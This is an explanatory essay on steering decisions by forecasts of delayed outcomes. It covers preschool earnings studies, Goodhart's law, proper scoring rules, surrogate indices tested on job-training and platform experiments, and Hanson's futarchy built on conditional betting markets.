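# Forecasts as stand-ins for delayed outcomes: futarchy, prediction markets and AI forecasters

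## Why steer by a forecast instead of the outcome

Many decisions are meant to achieve something that shows up only years later, or that nobody can measure well. Doctors want a cancer drug to lengthen lives, but most patients may outlive the trial, so researchers measure whether tumours shrink. Tumour size is then a stand-in measure, a quantity available now that people use in place of the outcome they care about. A forecast of the outcome can also serve as a stand-in. A regulator could use a statistical model, a betting market or an AI system to predict how long patients on each drug will live, and approve the drug with the longest predicted survival. Acting on the predicted outcome, without waiting for the real one, is *targeting a forecast*. Its most ambitious form is futarchy, economist Robin Hanson's proposed system of government in which voters define a measure of national welfare and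 betting markets choose the policies.

### One preschool, three ways to judge it

In the mid-1990s an Indigenous organisation in one US state began offering Indigenous four-year-olds a free year of preschool. More families applied than there were places, so the organisation held lotteries. Akee and Clark (2024), in *Preschool Lottery Admissions and Its Effects on Long-Run Earnings and Outcomes*, matched the applicants to tax records up to 2022 and found that attending raised yearly earnings in adulthood by a little over 5 percent. Because chance, not parental ambition, decided who won a place, the estimate is credible as an effect of the preschool. But it took about a quarter of a century to get, and Akee told Marketplace (2024) that tracking down the former pupils in person would have been costly.

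Suppose a school board must decide this year whether to fund a similar programme to raise adult earnings. It could run the programme for a few hundred children chosen by lottery and check tax records in 25 years. Few boards will wait that long, since 25 more classes of four-year-olds would pass through in the meantime. The result would also be old by then. When the lottery preschool opened, Head Start (the federal programme for poor families) reached under 4 percent of preschool-aged children in that state, and many families could not afford private places. A preschool that opens today may have more competitors. So even a board that waits has to forecast whether the old result still holds.

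The board can also steer by an early result, most obviously test scores. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for class size. The decision is due when only test scores are available, but smaller classes may raise earnings through skills that the tests miss. In Boston, test scores would have been a poor guide to preschool's later effects. *The Long-Term Effects of Universal Preschool in Boston* (Gray-Lobe, Pathak and Walters, 2023) used the city's admission lotteries and found that preschool had no detectable effect on state test scores, but increased high-school graduation and college attendance and reduced juvenile incarceration. In Texas, scores would have been a good guide. *Do State-Funded Pre-K Programs Improve Long-Run Outcomes?* (Mikdash and Zhong, 2026) found that access to public preschool raised earnings at 27 by about 4 percent in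 districts that took both three- and four-year-olds, and fourth-grade scores rose there too. In districts that took mainly four-year-olds, neither earnings nor scores changed.

Bailey, Watts and Hart (2026) gathered 29 randomized trials that tested education programmes and followed people into adulthood. On average, the programmes improved adult outcomes by about 0.05 standard deviations, although the gains in childhood skills had faded in between. Larger score gains at the end of a programme sometimes predicted larger adult effects, but the link was fragile and the number of trials was small.

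Researchers dispute whether IQ gains lasted even in the best-known case, the Perry Preschool in Michigan, which served a few dozen poor children in the 1960s. Bailey and colleagues report that its effect on IQ faded to nearly nothing within a few years, while its effect on achievement tests lasted. In *Perry Preschool at 50*, Baulos, García and Heckman (2024) reply that the IQ gains do not fade when measured correctly, and cite cognitive tests of the participants in midlife. Both camps agree that the participants went on to earn more, by roughly $7,800 a year between the ages of 20 and 40, compared with an average of $16,300 for the comparison group. Baulos and colleagues also describe a follow-up project that compared three preschool curricula. All three raised IQ, so a board choosing by IQ would have rated them equal. But by the age of 15, the children who had received direct instruction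 reported far more delinquency than the others, including five times as many acts of property violence.

The remaining choice is to steer by a forecast of earnings. *Quantifying the Life-Cycle Benefits of an Influential Early-Childhood Program* (Garcia, Heckman and colleagues, 2020) combined data from an experiment on a real programme with outside data to project lifetime benefits. It estimated a return of 13.7 percent a year, or $7.30 for each dollar spent. That projection drew on outcomes through midlife. A board deciding this year would need the same kind of number based only on the children's early results.

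### Goodhart's law

Test scores failed as a guide in Boston even though no one was trying to make them fail. They become even less reliable once people have a reason to push them up.

The economist Charles Goodhart ran into the general problem in the 1970s. Central banks could not control inflation directly, so each targeted a measure of the money supply that had moved closely with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdown looked most extreme for the measures the banks had targeted. He remarked, half as a joke, that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording is the best known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

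School test scores and later earnings are correlated because skill raises both. If a school's funding depends on its scores, staff have a reason to raise them in other ways, such as drilling the question formats or cutting time from whatever the test leaves out. The old correlation came from children who scored well because they had learned a lot, so it no longer describes the children taking the test.

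Tes, a British education magazine, reports that when one American school district replaced its old test with a new one, third-grade maths scores immediately fell by half a school year. Four years later, scores on the new test had climbed back to the old level. Researchers then gave the abandoned test to a random sample of classes and found that scores on that test had dropped by half a school year. Much of the district's reported performance seems to have been familiarity with whichever test counted. According to Education Week (2011), a National Academies panel found something similar nationwide when it studied the No Child Left Behind law, which sanctioned schools with persistently low scores. Gains shrank to about 0.08 standard deviations when measured on outside tests.

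How much damage selection pressure does depends on the errors in the measure. We can treat the measure as the true goal plus an error. If the errors are small and well behaved, the options that measure highest really are better. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes what happens as very large errors become more common relative to real differences in the goal. The correlation between measure and goal among the top picks falls to zero, so selecting harder gains nothing, and then turns negative, so pushing the measure up brings the goal down. A board that funds the single best scorer out of 200 programmes therefore runs a greater risk than one that uses the same scores to drop the worst ten. Not every stand-in measure becomes misleading, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on risks from AI, points out, but each one needs checking under the pressure it will face.

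### The way out, and the first doubt

If teachers drill the test, scores go up whether or not the drilling helps the children. A forecaster who hears about the drilling can lower the forecast of the children's earnings. Forecasts are attractive because they predict the outcome itself and can use any evidence, including the scores, attendance records, the Boston result, and the news that the district has started paying bonuses for high marks. The forecaster can drop any evidence that stops being informative. In principle, a preschool can improve its forecast only by changing what a well-informed person expects to happen to its pupils, and the straightforward way to do that is to run a better preschool.

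In practice, forecasters make mistakes that can only be corrected by checking their forecasts against outcomes. Suppose the board makes 40 funding decisions a year, each on a forecast of earnings 25 years out. It will have made 1,000 decisions before it can grade the first. If the forecasters start to overrate programmes with impressive reading scores in the third year, they may go on doing so for two decades. They can revise their forecasts as news comes in, but the board cannot check whether the revisions were improvements. Even once outcomes arrive, nobody can find out whether the forecasts for rejected programmes were too pessimistic, because those programmes never ran.

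It matters whether a forecast informs a decision or determines it. A forecast *informs* a decision if the board reads it alongside other evidence and may overrule it. It *determines* the decision if a rule converts it into action, for example by funding every programme with a predicted gain above 3 percent. Hanson, in *Futarchy*, argues for letting forecasts determine decisions. He reasons that official advisers may serve their own interests and that governments ignore good advice anyway, so a proposal should become law whenever a betting market clearly estimates that it would raise expected national welfare. But a fixed rule fully exposes the forecast to the problem Goodhart described, because everyone who wants the money knows which number to move, and the board can't overrule a number that looks odd. The distinction is blurry, since a board that has followed the forecast 200 times in a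 row is in effect letting it determine the decision, even if the rules allow the board to overrule it.

### Who makes the forecast

A statistical model uses records of people whose adult earnings are already known to estimate how their early results related to those earnings, then applies that relationship to the new children. One version, the surrogate index, combines several early results into a single predicted long-run outcome. The method is open to inspection, and it assumes that the relationship is the same for both generations.

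A prediction market draws its forecast from people who stand to lose money if they are wrong. Hanson argues that anyone who spots a bias in the price can profit by correcting it, while people who know less than they think eventually lose their stakes and stop betting.

An AI forecaster is a language model, usually with search and other tools, that gives probabilities for future events. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe ForecastBench, a test that asks such models 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks, on subjects from expected inflation to swimming records. The appeal for the board is that a model can give a probability for every version of every proposal, while a panel of economists might manage a handful.

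### Why honesty pays: the Brier score

Whoever makes the forecast, the board wants the forecaster's real belief, and the scoring formula can encourage or discourage reporting it. Under a *proper scoring rule*, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they truly believe. The best-known one for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, so a perfect forecaster scores 0, while one who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

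Suppose the question is whether the preschool's pupils will earn at least 3 percent more at age 30 than the children who lost the lottery, and a forecaster believes the chance is 70 percent. Reporting 70 percent gives a score of 0.3² = 0.09 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0.7² = 0.49 if it is no, so the expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If the forecaster reports 90 percent to look bold, the scores become 0.01 and 0.81, and the expected score worsens to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. A forecaster who knew nothing about the matter could get the same score by answering 50 percent.

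The same thing holds for any belief *p* and any report *q*. The expected Brier score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The forecaster cannot change *p*(1 − *p*), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The other term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

Some plausible scoring formulas can reward dishonest reports. If the board used the unsquared distance between report and result as the penalty, a forecaster who believed the chance was 70 percent would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and 0.30 for claiming certainty, and would learn to exaggerate. Squaring the error also rewards honesty when the forecast is a quantity, such as the percentage gain in earnings, because forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the average of the values they think possible, weighted by likelihood.

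The algebra assumes that the forecaster cares only about the score. Someone who badly wants the preschool to open may accept a worse score to get it funded, especially when the score won't arrive for 25 years.

### Reading a price as a probability

Prediction markets reward accuracy through trading. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the preschool's pupils earn at least 3 percent more, and nothing otherwise, and it trades at 62 cents. A trader who thinks the chance is 70 percent expects to make 8 cents on each contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. A trader who thinks the chance is 50 percent sells, which pushes it down. The price settles when nobody with money left to bet expects to profit by moving it, and onlookers read 62 cents as a 62 percent chance. To compare funding the preschool with not funding it, the board would need conditional markets, in which the exchange cancels all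 bets unless the board makes the stated choice.

Hanson's examples of markets that beat the alternatives include racetrack odds, which beat racetrack experts, and betting markets, which beat Hewlett Packard's own forecasts of printer sales. Hanson also concedes some flaws, including a bias on long shots where trading is costly. The bets in these examples all settle fairly soon. Over 25 years, interest alone would distort the prices. At 4 percent a year, a dollar due in 25 years is worth about 38 cents today. Unless the exchange paid interest on the stakes, a contract paying a dollar on a certain event would trade near 38 cents, and one on an event with a 62 percent chance would trade near 23 cents.

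### What a stand-in forecast has to pass

The board needs forecasts that are accurate over the horizon of its decision. A superb record of forecasting next month's inflation may be only weak evidence that a forecaster can predict what today's four-year-olds will earn in the 2050s.

There must also be a way to settle the forecast, which means declaring what happened so that forecasts can be scored and bets paid out. Earnings are easy to settle because tax offices record them. If the board cared about whether the children went on to live good lives, someone would have to judge that.

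The board also needs to know how much difference funding makes, and an accurate forecast of earnings does not by itself show this. Parents who seek out a preschool may be richer or more determined than other parents, so a forecaster could correctly predict that enrolled children will earn 15 percent more than the others even if the preschool adds nothing. The lottery allowed Akee and Clark to estimate the effect itself.

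Finally, the forecast has to stay accurate even when people whose money depends on it try to raise it. Schools learned the patterns of the old test and then, within four years, those of the new one. A preschool operator whose grant depends on a predicted earnings gain has good reason to study the model, market or AI system just as closely, and has 25 years to do so before anyone can check the prediction against actual earnings.

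## Predicting long-run effects from early results

A board that cannot wait 25 years for tax records can use the surrogate index, which combines several early results into one statistical forecast of the long-run outcome. Athey and colleagues (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2026) worked out when the method gives the right answer.

### How the surrogate index works

The method needs two sets of data. One comes from an experiment, where researchers know who received the programme and everyone's early results, but the long-run outcomes haven't happened yet. The other comes from past records of the early results and long-run outcomes of people outside the experiment. These records don't need to show who received any programme.

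From the past records, the researchers estimate a function *h*(*s*, *x*), the expected long-run outcome *Y* for a person with early results *s* and background *x*:

$$h(s,x)=\mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S=s,\ X=x\,]\quad\text{in the past records.}$$

They then calculate *h* for each person in the experiment from that person's early results and background. If a lottery decided who got into the programme, the predicted long-run effect is the average of *h* in the treated group minus its average in the control group.

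In the simplest version, *h* is a weighted sum. Suppose a school programme raises maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If each maths point in past records goes with $150 more in yearly earnings and each reading point with $100 more, the predicted gain in yearly earnings is 4 × $150 + 2 × $100 = $800. The weights come from the records, so nobody has to guess how much maths matters compared with reading.

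The same problem arises in a simpler case. A job-training programme raises the share of people in work after one year from 50 to 60 percent. In past records, people who had a job after one year went on to earn $10,000 more than people who didn't. The index therefore predicts an effect of 0.10 × $10,000 = $1,000 per person.

But suppose half of the $10,000 gap reflects ability. More able people find jobs more easily and would have earned $5,000 more anyway, so having a job adds only $5,000. Training moves 10 people in every 100 into work without changing their ability, and each of them gains $5,000. Averaged over all 100, the true effect is $500 per person, half of what the index predicts. If the past records contained a good measure of ability, the researchers could include it in *x*, and the prediction would fall to $500.

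### What has to be true

Athey and colleagues state three assumptions. *W* is 1 for people in the programme and 0 for everyone else, ⊥ means "is independent of", and a vertical bar means "among people with the same".

Assignment to the programme must be random, or as good as random among people with the same background:

$$W \perp \big(Y(0),Y(1),S(0),S(1)\big)\mid X \quad\text{in the experiment.}$$

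*Y*(1) and *S*(1) are the outcome and early results a person would have with the programme, and *Y*(0) and *S*(0) are those they would have without it. If a lottery decides who gets the programme, getting it is independent of these four values.

The early results must also carry the programme's whole effect, a condition called surrogacy:

$$W \perp Y\mid S,X \quad\text{in the experiment.}$$

If two people have the same early results and the same background, knowing which of them was in the programme should not help predict how they will do later. This fails when a programme works through something nobody measured, as when smaller classes build skills that tests miss. It can also fail even when the whole effect passes through the early results, if a hidden trait such as ability influences both those results and the outcome. In the training example, the employed people in the trained group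 include the ten whom the programme put into work, and these ten lack the others' advantage in ability. As a result, the trained group's employed members later earn about $830 less, on average, than the control group's employed members.

Finally, the past records must still apply, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. If *P* says whether a person comes from the experiment or the past records, then

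$$P \perp Y\mid S,X.$$

People with the same early results and background must have the same long-run prospects in both datasets. A recession or the programme itself could break this assumption. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from newspapers. Only devoted subscribers may read certain sections unprompted, so reading those sections predicts loyalty. A campaign that gets casual subscribers to read them would then raise the early result without making anyone more loyal.

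Athey and colleagues prove that the two datasets cannot show whether these assumptions hold jointly, because researchers don't know both the treatment and the long-run outcome for anyone in them. Using more early results makes surrogacy more plausible. Clicks on an ad may predict sales when the ads are informative, but a clickbait ad gets clicks from people with no interest in the product. Measuring time spent on the seller's website as well would help distinguish the two kinds of click. Similarly, using several tests instead of one makes teaching to the test less of a problem.

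### Two tests on job training

Athey and colleagues tested the index on data from GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, researchers had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and followed them for nine years. Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's long-run results, estimated *h* from 13,725 people in three other Californian locations, and tried to predict the nine-year averages from the first six quarters.

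| | Effect on employment (percentage points) | Effect on quarterly earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Measured over nine years | 6.4 | $249 |
| Surrogate index, first six quarters | 6.1 | $239 |
| Plain average, first six quarters | 11.7 | $327 |

Riverside pushed people to take any job they could find, so the effect was large at first and then shrank. Projecting the early gains forward would have overstated the effect on employment by more than 80 percent, and this method needed over six years of data to come close to the actual effect. The index predicted the effect well because, in the other locations, early employment only partly carried over into later years. With one quarter of data, however, it predicted a gain of only 1.1 points.

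The test was somewhat easier than it looks, because the nine-year average includes the six early quarters. Athey and colleagues also tested comparability directly, and it failed. People in Riverside did slightly worse in the long run, by about one percentage point, than people elsewhere with the same early results and background. The estimate depended heavily on the surrogacy assumption. Without it, the same six quarters of data were consistent with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise.

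The index underestimated the effect of another training programme by more than half. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) uses data from a randomized trial of Job Corps, which trains disadvantaged young people in the United States. It splits the participants at random into an "experiment" and a set of "past records", so the two groups are comparable by design. From earnings and employment in years two and three, the index predicted that the programme would raise fourth-year earnings by $7.05 a week, but the actual gain was $15.30.

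Hung and Chen blame hidden ability, which in this case pushed the prediction down. Trainees give up paid work while they train, so their early earnings are lower. In the records, people with low early earnings are often less able and go on earning little, so the formula's forecast for trainees is too low. Hung and Chen's correction uses two background facts as indirect evidence of ability, namely whether a person had a high-school equivalency certificate and whether English was their first language. It gave an estimate of $16.43, very close to the truth, but with a margin of error from about $1 to $32.

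### When the early and late effects have opposite signs

In the training examples, the index got the size of the effect wrong. An early result can also point in the wrong direction, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) explains it with a streaming service that wants to keep its subscribers and uses viewing time as its early result. Suppose that, of 100 subscribers, 80 would never cancel and 20 are close to cancelling. A redesign leads the 80 to watch an extra hour a week and the 20 to watch an hour less, and five of the 20 cancel. Average viewing rises by 0.6 hours a week even though the service has lost five customers. The redesign acted entirely through viewing, yet a company looking only at average viewing would have called it a success.

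This problem has long been a concern in medicine. *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (Liu, Levis and colleagues, 2026) mentions aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that received accelerated approval because it reduced amyloid plaque in the brain, even though its two late-stage trials gave conflicting results on whether patients did better.

It is often enough to get the sign of an effect right. Yang and colleagues show that when the task is to choose the best action for each person, errors in the size of an effect matter only if they change which action looks best. They tested this at *The Boston Globe*. In 2018 the newspaper offered 806 of its roughly 45,000 digital subscribers an eight-week discount, from $6.93 to $4.99 a week. Yang and colleagues built an index from six months of revenue and reading habits, and used it to work out which subscribers should get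 a discount.

After 18 months, Yang and colleagues used the actual revenue to work out which choices would have been best. The choices based on the index brought in $8 less per subscriber than those, with a confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more, and the two sets of choices agreed for 72 percent of subscribers. Choices based on early revenue alone did no detectable good compared with giving nobody a discount. This makes sense, since a discount lowers revenue at first and pays off only if it keeps people subscribing. The result for the index is encouraging, although a loss of $24 per subscriber, which the interval includes, would matter to a newspaper. Yang and colleagues also estimate that their approach was worth $4–5 million over three years across two experiments, but they projected that figure from the index.

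### What online platforms have learned

Online platforms have far more practice than school boards at predicting long-run effects from early results. Platforms with over 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year. Most of these experiments last two weeks or less, but the companies care about results such as how many people will still be using the app in six months. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating for the Long Term* what 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities agreed on at a day-long workshop. Some of the conclusions rest on company experience that outsiders can't check.

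Most participants thought that effects rarely change sign between the short run and the long run. They suspected that published work exaggerates the problem because reversals make better stories. Microsoft researchers looked for an experiment with a statistically significant result that later became significant in the opposite direction, and could not find one.

The best-known figure comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared conclusions drawn from an index based on the first 14 days with those drawn from 63 days of measurement. Across 1,098 variants of the company's personalization algorithms, the two agreed about 95 percent of the time. But a rule that always answered "no clear difference" would have agreed about 79 percent of the time, because that share of the 63-day results showed no significant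 effect either way.

Of the changes that the index would have picked for launch at Netflix, 79 percent were winners at two months, and none turned out to be significantly harmful. But the index found only 65 percent of the two-month winners. Zhang and colleagues argue that this loss is acceptable because two-week tests could let Netflix run up to four times as many experiments, and about 53 percent more would make up for the missed winners. A school board cannot make up for them this way, because it cannot quadruple the number of preschools it tries. Two months is also a short period for testing long-run predictions, and it includes the two weeks of data on which the predictions were based.

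The participants said reversals are more common in content quality, games that push players hard to spend money, and some pricing experiments. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes the clearest case on quality, in which Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer "quality terms", the parts of the ranking formula meant to favour better posts. Dropping the terms aimed at clickbait and ad farms mattered most. After one month these users were more active by most measures and were shown about 0.4 percent more posts. After two years they were less active than other users. The one-month figure comes from an internal Facebook document and the two-year result from a 2023 book, and neither workshop paper gives the size of the later drop.

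YouTube saw the reverse when it pushed down videos that it classed as "trashy". Watch time fell by 0.5 percent after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and passed the comparison group. When Facebook cut notifications to the relevant ones, time spent on the app also fell at first, but a year later it was higher than in the control group. A three-week test at YouTube or a one-month test at Facebook would have given the wrong answer about the long-run effect.

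Even when an early result gets the direction of an effect right, the size of the effect can keep changing for a long time. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners of the internet radio service Pandora to nine levels of advertising for 21 months. Listeners were about three times as sensitive to ads as a one-month experiment would have suggested. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, which reports a later Pandora experiment, found that the effect of ads on listening took more than a year to settle, while the effect on paid subscriptions settled in under six months. So a test that is long enough for one outcome can be too short for another, even in the same experiment.

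The Pandora case also shows how hard it is to learn these effects without randomization. Sigerson and colleagues report that the researchers tried many methods on ordinary listening records, including some that follow the same people over time and adjust for many characteristics. The estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. The experts expect the same problem with any index that relies on ordinary records. People with plenty of free time use an app more this week and are also more likely to be using it next year, so the records make this week's use appear to increase later use more than it does.

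### The case for simple early measures

Given these problems, the participants had little enthusiasm for elaborate indices. They found it hard to beat what they call an autosurrogate, the short-run effect on the same measure the company cares about in the long run, multiplied by a conversion factor if necessary. If the goal is to raise daily users in six months, the autosurrogate is the effect on daily users this week. Managers can understand it and investigate when it changes. Changes in an index built from dozens of variables may be impossible to explain, and people then stop trusting the index.

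This seems to conflict with the California and *Boston Globe* results, where the plain early measure did much worse than the index. Part of the explanation is that the platform experts mostly judged a measure by whether it led to the same decision as the long-run result. The plain average in Riverside would have passed that test because it correctly showed that the programme worked, even though it overstated the effect on employment by nearly a factor of two. The experts also list cases where autosurrogates do badly, including rare purchases such as travel bookings, new products, and platforms where revenue now comes at the expense of engagement. The *Boston Globe* discount involved a similar trade-off, giving up revenue now to keep subscribers. A preschool programme has no autosurrogate for adult earnings, because the children have no earnings to measure.

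### Metric gaming

Surrogacy and comparability can hold in past data but fail once a team starts trying to raise the early result, which one workshop participant called "metric gaming". In a company's past experiments, changes that got more people using the app after 7 days also tended to get more people using it after 60. A team that wants long-term users therefore starts sending everyone a notification every seven days, and the seven-day figure rises because the notification prompts people to open the app. In the earlier experiments, people may have come back on day 7 because they liked the app, which would also explain why they were still using it on day 60. A notification can bring people back without making them like the app, so the seven-day figure stops predicting long-term use.

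The participant offered this as an illustration, and the paper gives no measurements for it, but the mechanism follows from how an index works. Even if the statisticians fitted *h*, the formula that forecasts the outcome, without any error, it is still a fixed function of the early results, so anyone who can raise those results can raise the forecast. Goodhart's law therefore applies to a statistical forecast much as it does to a test score. A person predicting the trial's result could hear about the notifications and lower the estimate, but the formula stays the same until someone refits it using people who received notifications and whose later behaviour is known. That might take two months at a platform, but it would take 25 years for a preschool programme.

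This can happen without cheating. A team might try 50 notification schedules and keep the one with the best seven-day figure, which would tend to select whatever raises that figure most easily. Part of the winning schedule's lead would probably also be luck, a problem known as the optimizer's curse.

Sigerson and colleagues advise using an index only for changes that act through the same mechanism as the changes it was learned from. An index learned from notification experiments could badly mislead a team that is changing how posts are ranked, and even an index for notifications goes out of date as the notifications change. At least one participant disagreed and thought that broadly defined measures could apply across different kinds of experiment.

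### Why some long experiments are still necessary

The experts preferred to learn an index from past long-run experiments whenever possible, because randomization removes the influence of traits such as free time. But few companies have enough of these experiments, since an index with ten early results needs at least ten. The existing ones are also unrepresentative, because teams usually stop an experiment early if its effect is very large, good or bad, which leaves mostly modest effects. Tests of obviously bad changes are especially likely to end early, so there is less evidence about how well an index predicts harm.

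When researchers compare many experiments, chance differences between groups can make early effects seem to predict late effects better than they do. One group may happen to contain more keen users, who are more active both early and late. The experiment will then seem to have matching early and late effects even if the change did nothing. If researchers randomly shuffle the labels that say who received the change, all real effects disappear, but the measured early and late effects still correlate strongly across experiments. One remedy is to split each experiment's users in half at random and compare the early effect in one half with the late effect in the other.

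Checking an index takes far fewer long experiments than learning one, and even one or a few can show how far off its forecasts are. The index's margin of error can't show this because it reflects only chance variation in the sample, not bias from hidden traits. It can also be small because predicted outcomes vary less than real ones. In the Riverside test, the index's standard errors were 35 percent smaller than those from direct measurement, but this is a real gain in precision only if the assumptions hold.

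For these reasons Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "simply no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment". But companies often keep changing the product while a long experiment runs, so the final result reflects a series of changes rather than the one the team first wanted to test.

This advice would be harder for a school board to follow than for a platform. The board could check its index against the few preschool lotteries whose pupils have already grown up, if someone kept their early results. But those pupils attended preschool a generation ago, before any operator had a reason to raise the numbers that go into the index.

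## Futarchy: choosing policies by conditional betting markets

Hanson proposes letting market prices decide which policies become law. A statistical index keeps using its old formula after preschool operators learn a trick for raising early results, whereas traders who hear about the trick can sell the same afternoon, and have a reason to because a wrong price costs them money.

Hanson recalls in *My Best Idea* (2026), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that he first described conditional betting markets for choosing policies in 1996. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2000), which a journal published in 2013, he proposed a form of government based on them and named it futarchy "for no particular reason". Elected representatives would define and measure national welfare, and speculators would bet on what that welfare would be with and without each proposed policy. Hanson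 argues that futarchy deserves a prototype, but he does not claim to show that it would work.

### Why Hanson thinks it could work

Hanson argues that democracies fail mainly because they do not use knowledge that some people already have. In a survey he cites, only 29 percent of American adults could name their member of Congress. On subjects such as tariffs and immigration, policy often follows public opinion more closely than expert advice. He doubts that countries would adopt bad policies nearly as often if everyone knew they were bad. But a tariff can survive even when everyone knows it costs the country money, if the industry that benefits is well organised. Hanson accepts that governments also fail for other reasons, such as being unable to commit to a plan, but replies that futarchy could still be attractive if it did not make those problems worse.

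Hanson next claims that speculative markets are the best institutions we know of for pulling scattered information together. Betting markets came closer than major national polls to the result of US presidential elections in 451 of 596 comparisons. Florida orange juice futures improved on the government's weather forecasts. In laboratory experiments, even four traders with $4 and four minutes pooled their information well. These are short-run successes on questions with clear answers. He concedes that no study had directly compared market estimates with those of academic-style institutions, which supply much of the advice that futarchy would replace.

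The argument also depends on being able to tell afterwards how well a country has done. Hanson points out that people in Ethiopia are clearly less satisfied with their lives, on average, than people in Sweden, even if nobody could say what one particular Ethiopian should have for lunch. GDP is a rough measure of the difference, and legislators could add lifespan, leisure, the environment and happiness. The measure only has to show how the country fared in total, because traders already estimated the effects of individual laws when they set the prices. Ethiopia and Sweden are easy to compare, though, and legislators would have to agree on a definition of welfare precise enough to settle bets.

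Many economists will recommend a policy if a statistical comparison of countries suggests that it raises GDP. Hanson argues that they should be just as willing to recommend it if market prices imply the same thing. He reasons that convincing statistics will also convince traders, and that traders who still disagree probably have good reasons. This holds only if enough traders study the question to know the statistics exist. Careful researchers also try to separate a policy's effect from the reasons some countries adopt it, and market prices don't automatically reflect that separation. Economists' recommendations also go to ministers who can reject them, so an economist could accept that prices are equally good advice and still oppose using them to decide law.

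### A bet that the exchange can cancel

Suppose a state legislature is considering a bill to fund free preschool. In 25 years, an official agency will publish a score from 0 to 100 for the state's welfare. An exchange sells a pair of assets for $100. One pays $1 for each point of the score, and the other pays $1 for each point by which the score falls short of 100. Together they always pay $100, so the exchange takes no risk.

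The exchange opens two markets in the score asset. Trades in the *pass* market stand only if the bill passes, and trades in the *fail* market stand only if it fails. Ana thinks the score will be 65 if the bill passes, and Ben thinks it will be 60. Ben buys a pair for $100 and sells the score asset to Ana in the pass market for $62. Ana expects to gain $3 and Ben expects to gain $2. Traders in the fail market settle on $58. The prices imply that the bill will raise the score by 4 points, so it passes.

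| | If the bill passes | If the bill fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben's trade in the pass market | Stands | Exchange returns Ana's $62 and Ben's asset |
| Trades in the fail market | Exchange returns money and assets | Stand |

The exchange now cancels every trade in the fail market, and the traders there never find out who was right. Twenty-five years later the agency announces a score of 64. Ana's asset pays $64, so she makes $2. Ben paid $100 for the pair and sold one asset to Ana for $62, so his remaining asset cost him $38. It pays $36, so he loses $2.

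Ana and Ben didn't need an opinion on whether the bill would pass, only on what would happen if it did, because they would get everything back if it failed. But the chance of passage does affect how much they expect to earn. If everyone thinks the bill has a 5 percent chance, Ana's expected profit falls from $3 to 15 cents, which gives her little reason to study preschools. Hanson acknowledges that people who back unpopular proposals have little to gain. He suggests that they first try their idea on a smaller scale, or bet on other policies where the same insight applies.

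A cleverer version lets traders use the same money in both markets. The exchange splits each dollar into two claims, one that pays $1 if the bill passes and another that pays $1 if it fails. Ana can spend the first kind in the pass market and the second kind in the fail market. Let *N* be the event that the new policy passes, *W* the welfare score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and 1<sub>N</sub> a number that is 1 if the policy passes and 0 otherwise. An asset that pays *W* dollars if the policy passes is worth the average of *W* × 1<sub>N</sub>, and a claim on $1 if it passes is worth *P*(*N*). The price of one in units of the other is therefore

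$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[W\cdot 1_N]}{P(N)}=\mathbb{E}[W\mid N],$$

the expected score given that the policy passes. Futarchy compares this with E[*W* | *Q*], the expected score under the status quo *Q*. The difference equals the policy's effect only if its passage tells traders nothing else about the state, since otherwise it includes decision selection bias.

Ordinary prediction markets sometimes allow a rough version of the same calculation. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026), a blog post, describes the day a scandal hit Graham Platner, a candidate in Maine's Democratic primary. The market probability that he would drop out jumped from 9 to 96 percent, and the probability that the Democrats would win the election rose from 54 to 63 percent. Dividing the 9-point gain by the 87-point jump suggests that his departure would raise the Democrats'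 chance of winning by about 10 points. The calculation assumes that the scandal did not change their chances in any other way. A pair of conditional markets would have given an estimate before the scandal, when the party had more time to act on it.

### How big a gap is enough

Because prices fluctuate, Hanson's rule requires a clear price gap in favour of a policy. In his example, traders decide whether a company should dismiss its chief executive by trading its shares in two conditional markets. The board must dismiss the executive if the highest offer to buy in the "dismiss" market is above the lowest offer to sell in the "keep" market for 90 percent of the quarter's last week. For national laws he sketches a stricter rule, under which the gap must be at least twice the spread between buying and selling offers in each of two consecutive weeks. In *Futarchy Details*, a later post on the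 blog Overcoming Bias, he suggests fitting a statistical model to the prices and approving a policy only if chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

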